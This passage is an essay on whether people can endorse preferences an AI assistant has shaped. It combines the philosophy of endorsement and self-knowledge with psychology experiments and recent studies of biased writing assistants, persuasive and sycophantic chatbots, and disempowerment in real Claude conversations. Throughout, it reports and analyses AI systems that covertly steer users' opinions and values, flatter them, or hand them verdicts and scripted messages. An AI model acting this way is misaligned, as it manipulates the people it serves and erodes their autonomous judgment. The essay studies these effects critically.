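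The rule has an odd consequence, which Bykvist accepts. Suppose a woman could lead either of two lives. In the first, she would be neutral about her own life, scoring it 0, and would score the second −2. In the second, she would score her own life 6 and the first 8. She would prefer the first life whichever she led, but the rule selects the second because she would score it 6 while living it, and would score the first only 0 while living that. This is easier to accept on reflection, since she would be pleased with how she lives in the second life and feel nothing about how she lives in the first.

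But Bykvist's rule can't vindicate policy B, because he assumes that the preferences are "laundered", so that only rational, autonomous and authentic ones count. That assumption is acceptable in a theory of well-being, but we can't make it when testing influences, since whether Ines's new preferences are authentic is part of what we want to find out.

It is also unclear whether the 9 and the 7 are on the same scale. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* likens this problem to comparing two people's well-being. If policy B made Ines rate everything three points higher, her 9 would have been a 6 before, and policy A would win. Bykvist answers that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring each self's attitude relative to something that self is indifferent to. This would cancel the extra three points, since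 Ines would add them to that thing too, but it wouldn't help if each point had come to mean less to her.

Some philosophers would ignore the 9 when choosing a policy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes views that favor satisfying the preferences people already have but are neutral about creating new ones in order to satisfy them. On these views, the system should go by the 7 and the 4. This protects Ines, but it seems too conservative for children. It gives a father no reason to play his daughter music she has never asked for, unless the music serves something she already wants.

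When *Constructive Alignment* presents the endorsement constraint, it doesn't discuss the possibility that the system produced the person who does the endorsing. It does say that the result depends on the date of the evaluation. If Ines would score the clinic 9 after two years and 2 after ten, policy B could pass at the earlier date and fail at the later one. The paper mentions judging over a longer period as an alternative, but keeps the single date for simplicity. More generally, it concedes that alignment is "underdetermined" until someone decides which preference changes count as improvements.

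The paper's other constraints might still rule out policy B. One of them, bounded influence, limits how far the person's expected preferences can differ from those she would have had under a baseline policy, both at any one time and summed over time. Suppose we could measure how much pay matters to Ines on a ten-point scale, and that each month policy B moves her half a point further from the baseline. After a year the gap is 6 points, and the monthly gaps add up to 39. If the designers had capped the sum at 20, policy B would break the limit in the ninth month, even if she was happy by then.

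Much depends on the baseline, which the paper allows to vary. In education, it might be a human tutor rather than no influence at all. This is sensible, because a good teacher might change Ines just as much. But to choose a baseline, the designers must already have a view about which influences on her are normal.

Inner coherence limits how much a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values may conflict. Policy B might do well here, because she has less conflict once it has worn away her attachment to hospices. Epistemic integrity requires that the factual beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to become less accurate. That would rule out telling her that hospices never hire, but would allow praising the clinic's salaries if the figures are right.

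Empowerment under uncertainty seems the most useful of these constraints for Ines. When a system is unsure what a person wants, or her preferences are unstable, it should favor keeping her options open. In Ines's second year, this might mean reminding her of the deadline for hospice placements even though she has lately asked only about the clinic. She could ignore the reminder, but without it she might lose the placement because the system had decided too early which of her interests would last.

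## How well do people know what they endorse?

*Constructive Alignment* judges a system's influence by the preferences a person ends up with, so someone has to find out what those preferences are. Asking Ines may not be enough, because she may not know why she wants the clinic job. She might also give a different answer next week, and thinking hard about the question could make her answer worse. If we overrule her, we may only be expressing our own opinion of cosmetic clinics. Psychologists have studied all four problems, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

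### Knowing why one chose

The best-known evidence that people misunderstand their own choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

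In another of their studies, which is closer to Ines's situation, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Ines could probably recall many of the assistant's replies too, without thinking of them as a reason she wants the clinic job.

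Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. In a study of 152 students reading an extract from a novel, removing a description of a baby's filthy crib made no measurable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would. On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Rent is a plausible reason for preferring a better-paid job, so Ines would probably mention it whether or not it had influenced her.

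Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argue that participants may have been responding to cues about what the researchers wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and judged the last one finest without knowing why it looked finest to her.

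The latest evidence is much more favorable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Some of them made a hundred choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then estimated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these estimates with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately. Given a description of the housing task, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

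These participants could see the features and knew to pay attention to how they chose. They also didn't have to explain why traffic mattered to them as much as it did. The result is therefore compatible with the stocking study. Ines probably knows that pay now matters a great deal to her, which is enough for her to say whether she endorses wanting the job. To judge how she came to want it, she would also need to know why pay came to matter so much. She is more likely to learn that from her chat history than from introspection.

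### Defending an answer one didn't give

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give each person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out the swap in only 13 percent of cases (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*) and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers call this choice blindness, and it has been replicated in various domains (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*).

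Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements and left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just stated. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was extreme, but they still missed about a third of these. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

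The same group then tested whether altered answers could affect how people meant to vote. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) questioned 162 people during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. For 113 of them, the experimenters secretly changed about seven of twelve policy answers so that the total favored the coalition they opposed. These voters corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they discussed, and 92 percent accepted the false total as their own.

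The paper concludes that 48 percent of them were willing to consider changing sides, but only 10 percent switched from one coalition to the other. Another 19 percent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6 percent went from being undecided to supporting one. The remaining 12 percent counted in that figure were undecided both before and after, so the experiment hadn't changed their minds.

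Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants missed 60 percent of the altered answers, but nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other. Some spoke of strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions hadn't captured what they really believed. In an online version completed by 3,106 people, 5 percent of those given altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of the control group, but the difference was not significant. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

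People may also notice more than they admit. Grassi and colleagues ran a computer version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, which used color photographs, participants mentioned 56 percent of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84 percent afterwards. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they said anything. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, people identified only 29 percent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, so they probably did miss some of them.

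Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks. In the moral survey, anyone who claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong counted as having noticed, and few people said so. But such claims can vary a lot. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about one in ten adolescents pointed out a swap at the time, while more than half said later that they had noticed it.

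Choice blindness is mainly evidence about how stable people's attitudes are. It suggests that a single sincere survey answer can tell us little about what the person will say next. If the assistant kept a profile of Ines's goals and wrongly recorded that she put pay first, she might read it, accept it as her own view and find sensible arguments for it.

People can also misremember their past attitudes. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who thought they had freely agreed to do this moved towards the view in their essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. If we want to compare Ines's earlier and later views of the clinic, we can't rely on her to remember the earlier one.

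### When listing reasons makes things worse

Asking Ines to think carefully about her reasons before she answers can backfire. In a study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, *Thinking Too Much* (1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. Some wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated at about 0.11 with the rankings of experts at a consumer magazine, compared with about 0.55 for the other students.

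A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken, so Wilson and other colleagues (1993) used a better standard, the students' own later satisfaction. About forty women chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture. Those who had analyzed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous one, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the others were.

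Wilson's explanation is that people think of the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then adopt whatever attitude those reasons support. It's easier to say why a joke is funny than why a Monet is pleasant to live with. These samples were small, and the effect seems to depend on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how well others would like advertisements but better at estimating facts such as the lengths of rivers.

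The experiments cast doubt on reflecting by listing reasons, which is what questionnaires encourage. The clinic's advantages are easy to list, but Ines took a long time to understand what moved her at her grandmother's bedside, and she still finds it hard to describe. A form with a box for each reason could therefore tilt her towards the clinic, much as the assistant did. We might learn more by asking how she feels after a week on a hospice ward, without making her justify her answer.

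### Whose values make up the true self?

Ines's flatmate may be convinced that the real Ines wants to work in a hospice, but *Value Judgments and the True Self* (George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, 2014) gives the flatmate a reason to be cautious. In the first study, people were more likely to think that a behavior reflected someone's true self if they considered the behavior morally good. In the second, people's own moral values affected what they saw as another person's true self, so liberals and conservatives disagreed about it. The third used conflicts between feelings and beliefs, such as that of a man who is attracted to other men but believes homosexuality is wrong. Observers tended to place the true self on the side they approved of, whether that was the feeling or the belief.

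De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found the same tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. The finding suggests that when we call someone else's desire inauthentic, we may only mean that we dislike it, though it doesn't show that people are wrong about their own desires.

This could affect our reactions to the philosophers' examples. When psychologists turn kind Sally into a killer, it seems obvious that her new values aren't hers. If they had turned Chuck, who enjoys killing people, into a kind man overnight, many of us would hesitate to say that his kindness wasn't really his, even though he would have acquired it in the same way.

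Readers who admire hospice nurses may have a similar bias about Ines. Suppose she had always wanted to work in a cosmetic clinic, and the assistant had spoken warmly about hospices and briefly about clinics until she changed her mind. Fewer people would complain. But the assistant would have treated her the same way, so if its behavior is what was wrong in the original case, it is wrong here too.

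### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

Sometimes a person's considered judgment is worse than the desire it condemns. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck finds he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he concludes that he is weak and wicked.

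Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit for this. Weeks of talking and traveling with Jim have led Huck to see him as a person, so his action isn't just a lucky impulse. Huck is responding to the right reasons, although he doesn't recognize them as reasons.

This is awkward for a test of influences, because Jim's company is an influence on Huck. If we asked Huck on the raft whether he endorsed how it had affected him, he would say it had made him bad. The test would count against the friendship and in favor of the upbringing that taught him to see Jim as property.

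Frankfurt can say that the desire to help Jim is Huck's own. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, thinks about their journey together, and tears the letter up with the words "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He still believes he is doing wrong, but he has decided which desire will move him. This looks like a second-order volition, and Frankfurt never required such volitions to express a moral view. A weaker reply is that Huck reflects badly because he knows only the morality of his town, and would approve of what he did if he knew more. That may be true, but it replaces Huck's answer with that of an imaginary adviser.

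Watson would find this harder to say, because Huck would say his values are against helping Jim. A test that requires approval can give the right answer about Huck if it requires only that he see something good in his desire, such as loyalty to a friend, and not that he think it right to act on it. But even Frankfurt's reply works only once Huck has torn up the letter. Earlier, on the raft, he had taken no such stand, and anyone who relied on his opinion of himself would have misjudged him.

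### Is Moran's account too deliberative?

Taylor Carman accepts much of Moran's account of how a person's view of herself differs from other people's view of her. But he objects that Moran treats attitudes too much as if they were products of reflection or deliberation, which Carman finds implausible and unnecessary for Moran's main argument. Ines, for instance, may want to sit with a frightened patient for a few more minutes without having asked herself whether this is worth wanting.

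*Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics* (Russell, 2017) makes a broader complaint about philosophers, including Frankfurt and Korsgaard, who treat deliberate endorsement as the model of human agency. Russell thinks this model makes people too managerial and lucid, and prefers the portrayal of a married couple in Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*. At the start, the husband confidently lists his qualities for an interviewer while his wife struggles to describe herself. Years later, she writes in her diary that she doesn't know who she is, and seems almost relieved. Russell argues that not understanding oneself is a permanent part of human life and can be a source of ethical insight. If so, "I don't know" may be Ines's most honest answer about the clinic, and we shouldn't press her for a better one.

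Moran's replies to other critics contain a good answer to Carman. Moran says reason doesn't have to be articulate. A dancer following the music is using reason, because she can correct herself when she goes wrong. People may believe one singer performed better than another without being able to say why, or know the way home but struggle to give directions. Moran also accepts that people have no special authority about some of their attitudes. In the 2004 replies, he calls people's capacity to settle their attitudes by their reasons "partial, fragile, and imperfect".

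Counting inarticulate responses as reason defends the theory well but makes it harder to use as a test. The more kinds of response Moran counts, the less we can learn about someone's reasons by asking her. An experienced nurse may have excellent reasons for staying with a patient but, when asked, say only that she isn't in a hurry. We would learn more by watching whether she leaves when the patient wants to be alone.

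### Does reflection improve on first thoughts?

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection has the special power philosophers attribute to it. Philosophers often ask people to reflect because unreflective beliefs and desires may be mistaken, or may simply happen to a person. But reflection is also a mental process with hidden causes, so it can go wrong in the same ways. Requiring people to reflect on their reflections starts a regress like the one Watson found in Frankfurt. Kornblith also draws on psychological experiments to argue that the biases that produced people's beliefs often affect how they examine them, so people may end up more confident but no more accurate. For example, a shopper who reconsidered her choice of stockings would probably look at the knit again and feel surer of her choice.

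The best reply to Kornblith is that reflection catches enough mistakes to be worthwhile, which is a weaker claim than the one he attacks. Someone who reads a contract twice may miss the same clause both times, but people catch enough mistakes to justify the second reading. Kornblith can agree, since he doesn't deny that reflection sometimes helps. Whether it helps depends largely on whether the person has anything new to consider. If Ines reconsiders the clinic in bed with her phone, she will probably repeat what she thought before. She is more likely to find a mistake if she argues with a nurse who left the clinic after six months.

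Korsgaard could instead answer that a person who can step back from a desire has to decide whether to treat it as a reason, and that nobody else can decide this for her. On this view, reflection isn't mainly a way of becoming more accurate. This explains why Ines should reflect before she applies anywhere, but not why other people should treat her conclusion as evidence about the assistant.

### Relying on someone's answer

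Moran could respond to the experiments similarly. If Ines avows that she wants the clinic job for its regular hours, she commits herself to a reason for wanting it. She isn't reporting what caused the desire, so we can't refute her by showing that the assistant's praise helped to cause it. The shoppers who denied that a pair's position had affected them were wrong about a cause, but they could still avow their opinion that the last pair was the best.

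The moral survey makes this response less reassuring. Someone who reads the altered statement about surveillance and argues for it is thinking about surveillance, as the transparency condition requires. He seems to be making a sincere avowal, and he is now committed to what he says, even though he committed himself to the opposite a few minutes earlier.

Other people also sometimes need information that a commitment doesn't give them. Suppose Ines's flatmate has to decide whether to sign a two-year lease near the clinic, and wants to know whether Ines will still want the job in the spring. Someone investigating the assistant wants to know whether the regular hours really sustain Ines's desire. Neither can find out from Ines's avowal alone.

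Ines's avowal is still some evidence. Because she has told her friends that she wants the job for its hours, she may feel obliged to drop the plan if the hours turn out to be bad. Other people can also check whether her desire depends on the hours. But her claim is harder to check than those in the study by Morris and colleagues, who could compare what people said with a hundred choices of homes or films, because Ines will choose her first job only once.

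## How do AI systems change what people want and value?

Nobody can rerun Ines's year without the assistant to see what she would have wanted, but researchers can give an AI system to one group of people and not to another, then compare what the two groups want. Any difference is evidence of AI-shaped preferences, which are preferences people would not have, or would hold less strongly, if they had not used the system. Most of the recent experiments, however, did not measure whether AI changes people's values.

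### Four kinds of change

An AI system could change what Ines does, such as how late she stays up. It could change her factual beliefs, such as what she thinks hospices pay. It could change her opinion on a particular issue, such as whether nurses should be free to strike. Or it could change her values, such as how much pay matters to her compared with the good she does for patients. She uses her values to judge many issues and plans.

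A person's choices and values can change separately. If the assistant told Ines, truthfully, that the nearest hospice paid less than her rent, she might apply to the clinic without any change in her values. A slow change in her values might not affect what she did until she had to fill in an application.

The distinction matters when we ask whether she endorses a change. We can check a new belief against the facts, and she can judge a new habit or opinion by her values. If her values have changed, she has to judge the change by the values that resulted from it.

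### Behavior and the feed

Brown explains how a social media feed chooses what to show. The platform removes banned items, narrows millions of others to about 500, gives each a score, and then rearranges the best for variety. A simplified version of the score looks like this:

Value = Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties

Pr means the predicted probability, and the penalties apply to likely fake accounts, poor news sources and clickbait. Suppose the system is choosing between two videos for Ines at midnight, and measures viewing time in minutes. It predicts that she will watch a makeover clip for half a minute, with a 10 percent chance that she likes it, a 2 percent chance that she comments and a 1 percent chance that she shares it. The clip scores 0.1 for the like, 0.06 for the comment, 0.1 for the share and 2 for viewing time, or 2.26 in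 total. The system predicts that she will watch a talk on palliative care for only six seconds, with a 30 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a share. The talk scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.9, so the system shows her the clip.

The formula doesn't represent whether Ines wants to be someone who watches makeover clips. Brown notes that a viewer who spends twelve seconds on a video may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked up because his wife was talking to him. In each case, the system offers more videos like it. Ranking by behavior can therefore frustrate second-order desires even if nobody at the company intends it.

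Brown's philosophical argument draws on an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Their behavior shows that many people would choose in advance to use their phones less than they do. It doesn't show that the ranking formula is to blame, since people might also set limits on television or biscuits if they could.

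### Belief and a second opinion

In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether each array of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI system and could change their own. They did so on about 33 percent of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs and 0.3 percent of those where it matched.

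This effect is on belief, and it is fairly innocent in itself. Someone whose answer to a factual question differs from a trained system's has some reason to think again. The participants went wrong because the system was biased and they had no way of knowing. Ines would be in the same position if she asked her assistant what hospices pay and it gave her a figure that was too low.

### Opinions and the writing assistant

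Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment on writing assistants in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text biased towards one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

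*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and that people who did not accept the suggested text also shifted. The survey followed the writing task, so it didn't measure how long the new opinions lasted.

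The participants didn't notice the change. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the assistant's bias to them, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its influence. Williams-Ceci found this surprising because similar warnings protect people against misinformation.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The paper compares this with how news organizations affect which topics the public considers important. It doesn't establish that the selection changed anyone's opinion, but it describes an influence that a test of endorsement could easily miss. A writer who considers each suggestion on its merits, and honestly approves of it, can still end up with a one-sided essay. Similarly, Ines rightly approves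 of skilled work, regular hours and a secure rent, but she can't approve or disapprove of the points about hospices that the assistant never raised.

### A chatbot that argues

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* measured opinions about particular cases, despite the word "values" in its title. Fifty-three people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with another that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below it.

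When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant, so we can only say that the effect lasted.

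The result about strictness also rests on only 26 people. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them, although the paper reports additional analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. People's views on punishment changed much less consistently than their views on immorality, which suggests that their moral outlook as a whole had not changed.

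Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the paper infers from this that they were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a speaker is trying to change their minds and still find that speaker as convincing as one who isn't.

### Flattery with a warning label

The assistant in Ines's story influences her through warmth rather than argument, so research on sycophantic assistants, which flatter and agree with their users, is closer to her case. Earlier work by Myra Cheng and others found that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering assistant were then less willing to resolve it than people whose assistant did not flatter them.

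In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people about sycophantic AI reduces its influence on them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label during the conversation. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

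The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But no warning reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologize and make amends. The estimated effects on how right they felt were below 0.1 standard deviations, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible. Everyone in the experiment used the flattering chatbot, so the results don't show how much the flattery itself affected people. The experiment also measured only people's opinions of their own conduct and their intentions, and didn't check whether anyone later apologized.

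The warnings didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may work through those feelings. This makes it less likely that Ines could protect herself by learning how the assistant works. A banner about flattery might lower her opinion of the assistant, but she would still enjoy reading its next enthusiastic reply about the clinic. She could also easily believe a general warning that an assistant may do this, and assume it happens to other people. Reading her own year of messages in one sitting would be a much more specific warning, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

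### Values that move for an afternoon

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to each write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a man was deciding whether to accept a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city he and his partner both liked. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

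After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with various aims and rated how much each person was like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted everyone's average rating, because someone who rates all the aims 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates them all 3. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

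Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers values such as tradition and security, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The multipliers are the numbers of questions about each group. A positive score means a person gives more weight to her own interests than to her relations with other people.

After the conversations, this score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than among people who had only read the summary. The effect was similar for all three chatbots. The increase came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, which they considered without AI, the difference had disappeared.

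The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time may explain some of the effect. Participants' ratings of their chatbot didn't predict how much their priorities had changed. Participants didn't know the study was about values until the end. Their written advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but they did not converge on a common ranking of values.

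Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which normally changes over years, from the values active while she makes a particular judgment. Their experiment affected the active values. Even a temporary shift could matter a great deal to someone who makes a lasting decision during it. Suppose Ines talks over her career with the assistant and then asks herself whether she endorses wanting the clinic job. Achievement may weigh more with her then than it will the next morning, and by morning she may already have signed a contract.

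The moral judgments stayed changed for two weeks and the priorities did not. This doesn't show that opinions are easier to change than values, because one chatbot argued for a conclusion and the others were instructed not to. We don't know what would happen if a chatbot argued for a value for ten minutes. We also don't know what would happen if it gently favored one for a year, since the whole session in this experiment lasted about half an hour.

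### What people ask for in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use AI when no experimenter has chosen the topic or the chatbot for them. It draws on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. It uses "values" to mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

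The paper illustrates these definitions with a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. His value judgment is inauthentic if he cares about the forest but an assistant pressures him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs come first. His action is misaligned if he knows what he thinks but, short of time, submits a public comment that the assistant drafted and that doesn't reflect his position. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example closer to Ines's case in its summary of the research. Someone thinking of leaving a job begins to weigh titles or pay above creative fulfillment, which he actually values.

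A transcript doesn't usually show what a person values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to such results. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, a conversation is rated none if Claude helped the user clarify her own values, moderate if Claude became the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically handed over her moral judgment. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

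| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 60 | About 1 in 245 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 70 | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 47 | About 1 in 113 | About 1 in 6,000 |

The moderate and severe cases were concentrated in personal subjects, making up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software. Users usually asked for this kind of response, and few objected to it. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them, or what to text back, and Claude sometimes replied with a verdict on the partner's character or a complete script, down to how many hours to wait before sending it.

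The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving feedback may have changed. As Claude made fewer simple mistakes, for instance, users would have had fewer to report, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

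### Approval and regret

Users gave a thumbs up more often to the flagged conversations, which most worried the researchers, than to conversations in general. A thumbs up is a crude form of endorsement. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because those signs often included expressions of regret. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

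The researchers also tested whether training would discourage these replies. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. The researchers used a standard one to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and this did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

In about 50 conversations, users regretted sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. An AI-written summary of many conversations includes the quotations "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These illustrate what users said and may not be their exact words.

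"It wasn't me" is almost what Frankfurt's unwilling addict would say, and Moran might say that these people had sent a message they could not avow. But many of the messages had also led to rejection or a worse quarrel. A man who wins back his girlfriend with borrowed words may never disown them, though they were no more his than the words that failed. Another man may disown words he meant at the time because they embarrassed him. So even when people express regret, it is a poor measure of how often they act against their values.

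In the main sample, the researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, and their actions in 0.018 percent. They found no such signs for value judgments, but warned that the absence isn't evidence that such distortion doesn't happen. It would be detected only if a user realized that her values had been distorted and said so in the same conversation.

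Ines would probably not appear in these figures. She asks about drug doses and job openings, not about right and wrong, and each of her conversations would look ordinary on its own. The researchers examined single transcripts, so they could not have seen a pattern that takes a year to emerge. Their method is better suited to identifying people who hand over their judgment than people who lose some of it without asking to.

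It also can't show that Claude changed anybody, because there is no comparison group. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend who was just as quick to condemn him. Other assistants may have different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

### When the influence helps

An AI system can also help people find out what they want. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose attraction to men has come to play little part in his life. He notices that his feed shows him a lot of content for LGBTQ+ people, takes this to reflect his behavior online, and begins to wonder whether to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things with lesbian themes.

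The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms for self-knowledge, because each of us must make up our own mind. A person who, when asked whether she was angry, said yes on the basis of her wristband's reading would be missing the point of the question. Brown replies that Hao and House used the recommendations to raise a question, then answered it themselves rather than deferring to the recommendations. This seems right, and it fits Moran's account, since an outside prompt can start a person's deliberation without replacing it.

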